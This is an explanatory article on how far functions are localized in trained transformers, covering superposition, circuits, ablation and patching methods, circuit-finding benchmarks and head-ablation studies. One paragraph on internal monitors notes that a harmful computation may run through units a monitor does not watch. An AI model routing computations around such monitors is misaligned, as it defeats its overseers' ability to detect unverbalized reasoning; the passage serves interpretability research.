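# How far functions are localized in trained transformers

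## What it means for a function to be localized

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a chatbot produces its answers by repeating this step. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. Nobody assigns functions to parts of the network during training, so researchers have to find out afterwards where a given ability ended up. A function, such as adding two numbers or matching a verb to its subject, is *localized* when a small, identifiable part of the network performs it and does little else. At the other extreme, every part of the network contributes a little to every function.

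Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, has produced evidence both for and against the localization of functions. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount comes from the word "localized". It covers several claims that can be true or false independently, and people apply it to different kinds of network parts, some of which are several hundred times more numerous than others.

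### The parts that could hold a function

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers, a vector. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*: a running vector at each token position that every part of the network reads from and adds to. The network then works through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", an older and simpler kind of network). If rᵢ is the stream after layer i, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of that layer's two blocks, then

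rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a part can remove what an earlier part wrote only by adding its negative. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

An attention block consists of *attention heads* that run in parallel. Heads are the parts that move information between positions. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, then copies a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the block's output is the sum of the heads' individual outputs, so it makes sense to study or remove one head at a time. An *MLP block* handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear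 function, and maps the result back with a second matrix. Each entry in the longer list is an *MLP neuron*.

The coarse units of a model are its heads and whole MLP blocks, together called *components*. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, each with 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. "One percent of the model" can therefore mean two heads or three thousand neurons, depending on the unit counted.

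A function may also be localized in a direction in the residual stream, rather than in a component. A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a *direction* is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as how formal the text is. Multiplying the stream by the direction, entry by entry, and summing the results gives a single number for how strongly the property is present. Many components may write to the same direction. The architecture does not favour any direction in the stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so no individual entry of the stream is special. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives some reason to hope that single neurons stand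 for single things.

### Why a neuron is an uncertain unit

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons or dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network represented more than two by letting their directions overlap.

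In the simplest case, two features, x and y, share a single number, h = x − y. The estimate of x is h with any negative value replaced by zero, and the estimate of y is −h treated the same way. If x is 0.8 and y is absent, h is 0.8 and both estimates are exact. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, h is 0.3, so the estimate of x is far too small and the estimate of y is zero. Sharing causes little error on average when x and y hardly ever occur together, and most of the things a language model might need to represent are absent from most sentences.

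Removing a neuron shared by several features damages all of them, so the damage may look broad even though each feature has a definite direction. A feature spread over many neurons can also survive the loss of any one of them, which makes a neuron that contributes to the feature look irrelevant.

Researchers have not settled how much of this happens in full-sized language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis, and cites work in which neurons with mixed meanings appear even though the network has room for every feature. Some of the apparent mixing may also come from neurons that respond to a word's form rather than its meaning. A neuron that fires for both river banks and financial banks could be tracking the word "bank" before the model has determined which sense is meant. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*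 (2026) attributes most of the shared neurons it examined to word form.

Neurons have also done better in recent tests than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reproduce almost all of its ability to match verbs to subjects. Units that researchers extract with a separately trained network to get around superposition did no better. Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP block, after the second matrix, where the individual axes have no particular meaning. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the neurons themselves. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss the neuron as a unit, although one cannot assume in advance that a given neuron does one job.

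### Circuits, and a sentence about Mary and John

A *circuit* is a subset of units and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers have most often looked for the circuit behind *indirect object identification*. For example, a competent model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects (such as a drink) and studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task's appeal is mostly practical. The right answer is a single token, the wrong answer is obvious, and swapping the names changes the answer without changing the grammar. Researchers also know roughly what to look for, because a simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard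 the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent study of the same model, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent, presumably because it also counts any continuation that is neither name as a miss. The task is easy for newer small models, and all five that Li and Subramani tested got 100 percent. Researchers still use it as a measuring tool.

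Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Whether that counts as small depends on the unit, since it is 18 percent of the model's 144 heads but 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit contains no MLP blocks because the experiments left them unchanged. Removing a single MLP block usually did little harm, except in the first layer, but removing all the blocks after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes only part of what the model needs for the task.

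### Four things "localized" can mean

To test a claim that a model chooses between Mary and John in a set of units S, researchers use *ablation*. They replace the activations of selected units with zero, an average or values from another input, and see which abilities the model loses.

The claim that a function is localized in a set of components S may be a claim of *necessity*, meaning that removing S damages the behaviour. Barez and colleagues define necessity as 1 minus the ratio of the model's score without S to its full score, so 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. Removing anything from a network may do some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

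*Sufficiency* is the claim that S can do the job when the other units are ablated, measured by the share of the full score that remains. Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. If a model contains two separate mechanisms for picking the name, each may be sufficient while neither is necessary. A unit can also be necessary without being sufficient. Barez and colleagues describe the "induction head", which continues a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time, but needs an earlier head to mark each token with the one before it. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient together, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

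Neither property shows that S is *for* choosing names. Showing that requires *specificity*, which means that removing S damages this behaviour much more than unrelated ones. The accuracies below, in percent, are invented for two imaginary models, X and Y, on two tasks after one of two sets of units is removed.

| Units removed | X: choosing the name | X: addition | Y: choosing the name | Y: addition |
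|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Set A | 31 | 91 | 31 | 35 |
| Set B | 93 | 40 | 34 | 40 |

In model X, losing set A ruins the choice of names but spares addition, while losing set B does the reverse. Neuropsychologists, who look for the same pattern in patients with brain injuries, call it a *double dissociation*. The row for set B is needed to rule out the possibility that choosing names is a fragile skill that suffers from any damage. It shows that model X can still choose names after damage that wrecks addition.

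Set A is as necessary for choosing names in model Y as it is in model X. Without it, accuracy falls from 96 to 31 percent in both models, a necessity of 0.68. But in model Y, accuracy on addition also falls by 59 points, compared with 3 in model X. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the effect on the target task divided by the summed effects on all the tasks tested, which gives set A a specificity of 65/68, or 0.96, in model X and 65/124, or 0.52, in model Y. With two tasks, 0.5 means equal damage to both. Set A in model Y might be something every task needs, such as the components that turn tokens into usable representations, and an experimenter who tested only names could not tell.

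Results from real models are less clean than those from model X, though some come close. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ablated the neurons that mattered most for individual language tasks in six models. Accuracy fell by 20.4 percent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 percent on tasks of other kinds. Ablating neurons selected for physical reasoning lowered accuracy by 16.0 percent on other physical-reasoning tasks and by 4.1 percent elsewhere.

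All of these figures are averages over many examples, so they can hide differences between examples. *Consistency* is the claim that the same units matter from one example of a task to the next. Li and Subramani measure it by finding the most important units for each example, collecting those that recur in at least, say, half of the examples, and calculating what share of each example's important units the collection includes. If every sentence relies on 100 neurons and only five neurons recur that often, the share is at most 5 percent. Removing those five might still hurt performance, so the set could pass a test of necessity while leaving out nearly all the neurons the model uses on any particular sentence.

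### Computed in many places, readable in one

These four claims don't distinguish where a property can be read from where it is computed, and the two are often confused. A property can be easy to read at one place in a model even though the model computed it across several places.

A property can be localized in the space of activations but not among the model's components, because the residual stream sums the components' outputs. Suppose 100 components each add 0.05 along some direction, for a total of 5, and later parts of the model treat the property as present when the total is above 3. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, would easily find this one. Removing any one component leaves 4.95, so later parts of the model still treat the property as present. Erasing the direction from the stream removes the property.

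The sentence about Mary is a real example of this. Just before GPT-2 small produces its answer, the preference for "Mary" over "John" can be read from one vector at the last token, but 26 heads working at several positions produce that preference.

Finding a property at some place in a model does not show that the model uses it there. Barez and colleagues insist that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether it has a causal role. A complicated enough probe may even compute the property from other information in the activations. The obvious check is to erase the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This test is conclusive only if the behaviour changes, because a model that behaves the same may hold the same information somewhere else.

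These distinctions determine what a monitor of a model's internals can reliably do. Arora and colleagues express the hope that such monitoring can catch reasoning steps that a model does not put into words. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can use information that is readable in one place, wherever the model computed it. A monitor that watches particular heads or neurons needs those units to matter consistently, because otherwise a harmful computation may run through others on the next input. If the units are to be switched off, they also need to be specific to that computation, or the model will lose other abilities too.

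## How ablation and patching measure localization

Most claims about which heads or neurons a function depends on come from ablation, or from methods that estimate its effects with less compute. An experimenter has to decide which units to replace, what to put in their place and how to measure the damage. These choices can determine whether the same units look essential or irrelevant.

### What to put in place of an activation

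*Zero ablation* replaces a unit's activation with zero. It is easy and needs no other inputs, but using it assumes that zero means "no information". Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 7.9 and 8.1 on every input. It carries almost no information about the text, but the later layers were trained to work with its constant contribution of about 8. If the activation is set to zero, the model may fail simply because those layers receive an input unlike any they normally get. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) warn in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that zero ablation can break a model even when the ablated units are unimportant.

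*Mean ablation* replaces the unit's value with its average over some set of inputs. For the neuron above, that average is about 8, so the ablation changes nothing, which is the right result. But the average can also be a value the unit never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of the inputs and at 10 on the other half has a mean of 5.

*Resample ablation* replaces a unit's activation with the one from a run on a different input, so the value is always one the unit really takes. It removes only what differs between the two inputs, so the second input partly defines the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of replacing a name in the sentence about Mary and John with a random one. The experiment then measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it comes to produce the right name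 at all.

Zero and resample ablation can disagree without either being wrong. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a program, so they knew how it worked. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling that connection changes nothing, while zeroing it destroys information the model needs. The connection belongs in the circuit only if tracking position counts as part of the task. They argue similarly about Mary and John that zero ablation suits a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits one that only chooses between names. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and treat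 all three ablations as uncalibrated doses of one intervention.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
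2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run and not in the second, the component's activation was enough to restore the answer. Resample ablation copies the activation in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the component is necessary for the answer. The two tests can give different results when two heads both carry the fact, because either head can then produce the answer without the other.

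Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's tokens instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP activations peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak didn't stand out when they swapped names instead, and it was two to five times lower across their settings. On the task with Mary and John, the two methods also identified different heads, and noise made one head that normally helps look harmful. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, though they call their evidence tentative.

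### How to measure the damage

The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right token first. It misses any damage too small to change the top answer. Such damage does show up in the *logit difference*, which is the score of the right token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. *KL divergence* compares the whole distribution of next-token probabilities before ablation, p, with the one after, q, by summing p × log(p/q) over all tokens.

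The table gives invented results for a model choosing only between "Mary" and "John". Unit A supports the right answer and unit B works against it.

| Measure | Intact model | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Logit difference | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.998 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Accuracy doesn't change in either case. The probability of the correct answer changes clearly for A but barely for B, because it was already close to 1. KL divergence can be used for any task because it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether a unit is helpful or harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it detects units like B.

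To compare tasks, researchers rescale these measures. For a circuit C, *faithfulness* is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is usually the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. It is a measure of sufficiency, with the fully ablated model as its zero point.

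### Estimating the effect of every patch at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, slow for the model's 32,491 *edges* (the connections that carry one component's output to a later one), and impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

*Attribution patching* replaces the separate runs with an estimate. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, yields the gradient of the measure M with respect to every activation: the rate at which M changes as that activation changes slightly. The estimated effect of replacing activation a with a′ is

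(a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

For a head, whose output is a vector, one multiplies entry by entry and sums the results. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every unit in the model.

Suppose the logit difference depends on one neuron's activation as M = 4a − a², with everything else fixed. The gradient is 4 − 2a. If a is 1 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, the gradient-based estimate of the patch's effect is −0.5 × 2 = −1. The true effect is −1.25, since M falls from 3 to 1.75. If a is instead 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the gradient at the clean value is zero, so the estimate is also zero, but the patch would reduce the logit difference from 4 to 0.

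Hanna and colleagues designed *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) for this problem. It blends the two prompts' token vectors in several proportions, usually five, and averages the gradients at each blend. If the neuron's activation moves evenly from 0 to 2 across the blends, the gradients are 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. Their average is 1.6 and the estimate is −3.2. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the measure. On the clean prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every unit and plain attribution patching estimates no effect for any of them.

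*Relevance patching* (RelP) keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. Many MLP blocks use a nonlinear function that multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds this factor constant, so the function multiplies its input by a fixed number. It also holds constant the divisor in the normalization steps that rescale the residual stream. In the example, M equals a × (4 − a). With the second factor held at its clean value of 2, the estimate for the second case is −2 × 2 = −4.

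*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead corrects the estimate for curvature by adding ½(a′ − a)² times the second derivative, which is −2 here.

| Change in activation | True effect | Attribution patching | EAP-IG, five steps | RelP | Curvature correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.5 | −1.25 | −1.00 | −1.20 | −1.50 | −1.25 |
| 2 to 0 | −4.00 | 0.00 | −3.20 | −4.00 | −4.00 |

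The correction is exact only because the example is quadratic. In the first case, RelP overestimates the effect by as much as plain attribution patching underestimates it. In the second, RelP gives the true effect, while plain attribution patching estimates no effect.

### Where the estimates go wrong in real models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts about two people and a gift. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Attribution patching did better on attention in GPT-2 small, where its correlation was 0.979, slightly above RelP's 0.962. Both methods did worst on the largest model tested, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, where RelP's correlation was 0.55 to 0.62 depending on the part of the model, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 in the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Two models do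 not establish a trend, but the drop is a reason to check the estimates against exact patches in any larger model.

Gradient-based estimates can also miss the effect of patching an attention head. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes hardly affect it, so its gradient is close to zero, even though a full replacement could redirect it to another token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the later steps. They also found units with large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, so a small error in either can cause the method to miss the unit. Randomly dropping parts of the backward pass helps find many of these units.

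Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the unit. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. They propose making a quick estimate for every unit, calculating the ratio of the curvature term to that estimate, and correcting only the units where the ratio is high. In the example, the ratio is 0.25 for the first change and infinite for the second. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version of the correction cut the error by up to 82 percent.

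### Which methods find circuits best

Mueller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on four kinds of task and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. They built circuits of many sizes with each method and measured how much faithfulness differed from 1 on average, so a perfect score is 0. Random circuits scored around 0.7. EAP-IG did best overall, scoring 0.04 or less on the Mary and John task in all four models. Plain attribution patching sometimes did better, scoring 0.18 on hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where EAP-IG scored 0.22.

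Exact patching of edges did not always perform best, although the other methods approximate it. On the Mary and John task it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of this. The other likely reason is that it measures the effect of removing each edge alone, while a circuit test removes thousands together. If two edges can compensate for each other, removing either one alone has little effect, so both look dispensable even when removing both would do damage.

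Circuits found with resample ablation also outperformed those found with mean ablation, but Mueller and colleagues used resample ablation in the final test too, which weakens this result as evidence for the method.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up competition on the same benchmark, in which two approaches did well. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful when the team resampled the training examples. This second approach matched or beat EAP-IG in most of the tests the team entered, but did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B (0.45 against 0.14).

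EAP-IG looks much weaker in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026). They compared it with ACDC, an older algorithm that removes edges one at a time and measures the effect of each removal on the remaining circuit. They tested models from Pythia, a family built for research, on copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ACDC's circuits were right 88 percent of the time, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size were right 2 percent of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that ranking edges separately can yield a set that does not connect into a working circuit. Mueller and colleagues did not test ACDC, and they averaged over circuit sizes up to the whole model, whereas ACDC's circuits in this study held about 3 percent of the edges. EAP-IG may therefore rank edges well overall and still be poor at finding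 the smallest circuit that works.

### The same circuit under different ablations

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small recovers 87 percent of the model's logit difference when they mean-ablate everything outside it. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small variations. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score, to a median well above 100 percent in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' own description of the circuit. Using resample ablation and ablating at every token position each lowered the score. Scores also varied widely between prompts, by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half. If Wang and colleagues had made other reasonable choices, they might have included different edges in the circuit.

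The copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues allow a direct comparison of all three ablations. They extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common words and found that some edges appeared in only one circuit. If those edges specialize in the words for which ACDC selected them, adding them to the edges that all the circuits share should raise accuracy more on those words than on others. The table shows the gain on those words, then the gain on other words, in percentage points.

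| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

The small advantage on the edges' own words was statistically significant only under resample ablation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the ablation method probably produced it. The figures support this only in part. Zero ablation left the larger models' accuracy close to chance, so an advantage could hardly show up. Under mean ablation, the advantage was larger in the bigger models but too variable to be significant. The size of the gain depends more clearly on the method. Adding the same kind of edges to the 1.4-billion-parameter model's shared circuit gains 76 points, 14 points or almost nothing, depending on what replaces the rest of the network.

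Broader conclusions can be less sensitive to the choice of ablation method. Li and Subramani used zero ablation to compare circuits made of components with circuits made of neurons, and they reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

### Controls for a claim of localization

Li and Subramani, who compare each circuit with a matched random set of units, draw that set from outside the circuit and calculate

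(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If accuracy is 90 percent in the intact model, 75 percent without the random set and 30 percent without the circuit, the result is 0.5. Ignoring the random set would give 0.67. The random set needs to match the circuit in the types of components as well as their number. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks are about 4 percent of the components but up to 41 percent of a circuit, so a random set not matched by type would consist almost entirely of heads, and removing it would be a much milder intervention.

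Even a matched random set can be too weak a baseline. Every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges, but the random edges did not have to connect, and scattered edges are unlikely to carry a signal from input to output. Circuits for unrelated tasks are a stronger baseline because their units matter for some task. Li and Subramani measure how much performance on a task drops when they ablate its own circuit, then subtract the average drop on that task when they ablate the other tasks' circuits. A result near zero means that the circuit is no more important to its own task than the other circuits are.

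Researchers must test components on different examples from the ones they used to find them, because among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will score highly on any set of prompts by chance. Li and Subramani search on 1,000 examples and test on 200 others. Bayat Makou and colleagues use a third set to choose the circuit's size. The private test set of Mueller and colleagues contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

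Finally, the test has to ablate everything outside the claimed circuit. Many studies find a set of edges but test it with every outgoing edge of any component in the set left intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges shared by all their circuits both ways. Accuracy was between 12 and 62 percent, depending on the model, with only those edges intact, and between 51 and 99 percent with the extra edges left in.

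## Attention heads that single abilities depend on

The first ablation experiments on attention heads suggested that most of them contribute little to a transformer's performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model. The encoder, the half of the model that processes the English sentence, has 96 heads. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality in only eight cases, and in four of those the translations got better.

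Michel and colleagues found that the models could do without most heads one at a time, but still needed the majority of them. When many heads were removed together, starting with the least important, the translation model could lose 20 percent of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, an early language model from Google, could lose 40 percent. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed attention heads from an English–Russian translation model while it continued training. They attached an adjustable gate to each of the 48 encoder heads and penalized the model for every open gate. Removing 38 heads lowered translation quality by only 0.15 points on the standard BLEU scale. The heads with recognizable roles were removed last. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some linked verbs to their subjects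 or objects, and one picked out the rarest words in the sentence. But functions can move between heads during further training, and some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The original model may therefore have used more heads than the pruned encoder needed.

### Finding five heads among a thousand

Both 2019 studies measured performance on a whole task, so they did not test specificity. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each ability, they looked for the five heads whose removal damaged it most.

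Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. A greedy search would remove each head in turn, keep the most damaging one out, and repeat this until five were gone, which takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues needed as few as 100. For mathematics, their search works like this:

1. Take 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.
2. Draw 100 random sets of about 20 heads each, balanced so that every head is in about two sets.
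3. Zero all the heads in one set, measure the model's accuracy on the problems, and restore the heads. Do the same for every set.
4. Fit an equation that predicts each accuracy as a baseline plus one number, xⱼ, for each head j in the set.
5. Pick the five heads with the most negative numbers, remove them together, and test the model on the full benchmark.

The fourth step has 1,024 unknowns and only 100 measurements, so infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well. Bair and colleagues choose among them with *Lasso* regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the xⱼ. The penalty pushes most of the xⱼ to exactly zero. Recovering a mostly zero list from a few combined measurements is called *compressed sensing*. In theory, finding k important heads among N takes a number of measurements proportional to k log(N/k),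 which grows much more slowly than N.

The method assumes that only a few heads matter much for the task (sparsity) and that the damage from removing several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from removing each (additivity). If removing head A lowers the score by about 30 points and removing head B lowers it by about 10, the regression can find both by comparing sets that include each head with sets that don't. But if A and B do the same job and either one is enough, removing just one won't lower the score. With 100 random sets of 20 heads, A and B would appear together in a set in only about 4 percent of searches, so the method will usually miss pairs of heads that can replace each other.

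Heads interact in these models. *ProxySPEX* (2025) presents a method that also estimates these interactions, which grew markedly in the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Bair and colleagues did about as well without estimating them. Removing the five maths heads they found with 300 evaluations lowered the model's GSM8K score by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 for heads they found using ProxySPEX and 500 evaluations. They ran ProxySPEX on only three layers to save computation. Their search can evidently still find heads whose removal does a lot of damage on its own, even though it ignores interactions.

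### What the models lost

The table shows the average drop in score, in percentage points, when five heads are removed, first on the ability itself and then on four general benchmarks of common sense, reading, science and general knowledge.

| Ability | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 40.6 / 1.0 | 60.5 / 1.0 |
| Programming | 11.7 / 0.7 | 34.9 / 3.7 |
| Swearing on request | 80.0 / 0.5 | 61.2 / 0.3 |
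| Rhyming | 18.3 / 2.7 | 27.7 / 3.6 |

Zero ablation of the maths heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5 to 37.8 percent in Llama and from 82.6 to 22.1 percent in Qwen. Removing five random heads from Llama lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on average, though this varied a lot between draws. Mean ablation of the maths heads lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, so the choice of zero ablation does not explain the effect. The swearing results are less certain because the test has only twelve prompts and the drop in Qwen varied by about 30 points between runs.

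These results are much more specific than those of Li and Subramani, who found that circuits made of whole components generally lack specificity. But averaging over four benchmarks obscures some damage. Removing Qwen's programming heads lowered its score by about 9 points on the common-sense test and by less than 1 point on the general-knowledge test.

Disabling the maths heads that Bair and colleagues found with GSM8K lowered Llama's score on a set of bare calculations by 60.2 points, and disabling the heads found with the calculations lowered its GSM8K score by 37.2 points. These heads are therefore unlikely to handle only the wording or format of one benchmark.

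Two heads, in neighbouring layers halfway through the model, account for most of Llama's drop in performance. Removing just those two lowers its GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues point out that earlier research on arithmetic had identified both heads, and that one mostly attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. This suggests that the model needs these heads to fetch the numbers, while other parts of the model do the calculation.

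Choosing which operations to perform in a word problem also seems to depend on particular heads. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied why an irrelevant clause can make Llama 3.3 70B fail at an easy problem. They traced the failure to this stage and to a small set of heads that attend to the irrelevant clause. Some of these heads make the wrong plan more likely, and others make it less likely. Strengthening the second group corrected 51 percent of the failures, while ablating either group made accuracy collapse on problems that the model normally solves.

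*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a counterexample from the same subject, sign errors. No single attention head carried the wrong sign. Ablating the most influential head had less than 7 percent of the effect of ablating the relevant MLP blocks together, and it never changed the sign of the answer.

### Heads that many tasks need

The search sometimes returned the same heads for several unrelated abilities. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads* and found them in five of the six models, always in the first two layers. Removing one such head from the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B reduced the model's maths and programming scores almost to zero and lowered its score on the general benchmarks by 37.9 points. When given a maths problem, the model repeated a single sentence. On one programming test, it answered every question with a function that checks whether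 a number is prime. However, its scores for swearing and rhyming barely changed, so a universal head is not necessary for every ability.

Bair and colleagues excluded universal heads from the sets in the table. This is reasonable if the aim is to find specialized heads, but the exclusion itself makes low damage to other abilities more likely. The results show that some heads are specialized, but they don't show that the heads an ability needs most usually are.

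Some of the heads left after this exclusion may still do fairly general work. Four of the five maths heads listed for Qwen2.5 7B are in the first two layers, and one of those four is also on the list for rhyming. A head in the first layer receives only unprocessed tokens, so it is more likely to prepare the input for later layers than to take part in the reasoning.

### What five heads leave out

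Bair and colleagues say the heads they identified for a task are necessary but not sufficient for it. In preliminary experiments, the model did poorly when they kept those heads and removed most of the others.

Pruning experiments indicate roughly how many other heads mathematics needs. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested four models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K while removing heads, starting with those judged least important to the models' written reasoning. Accuracy held up at first, then dropped sharply, and had fallen by half once 12 to 15 percent of the heads were gone.

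Mishra also shows that a measure can easily exaggerate localization. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step, a single head accounted for 97 percent of the total importance when importance was measured by the effect on the final answer's tokens. But by that point the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning and only has to copy it. Pruning 40 of the model's 336 heads according to this measure left accuracy 27.6 points lower than pruning 40 according to their effect on the reasoning.

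The exact set of five heads is also uncertain. Bair and colleagues compared their maths heads for Llama 3.1 8B with the five that did the most damage when removed individually. With 100 evaluations, the search recovered only a third of those heads on average, and with 300 it recovered 53 percent. They think the overlap is low because only two of the heads matter much, and the rest have small effects that are hard to rank. The lists for other abilities fit this explanation. For swearing, all four search methods they tried found the same head, and removing it alone cut the number of swear words by 82 percent, but the other four heads on each list were different. For some abilities, one or two is therefore a better estimate than five of how many heads matter.

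### Induction heads

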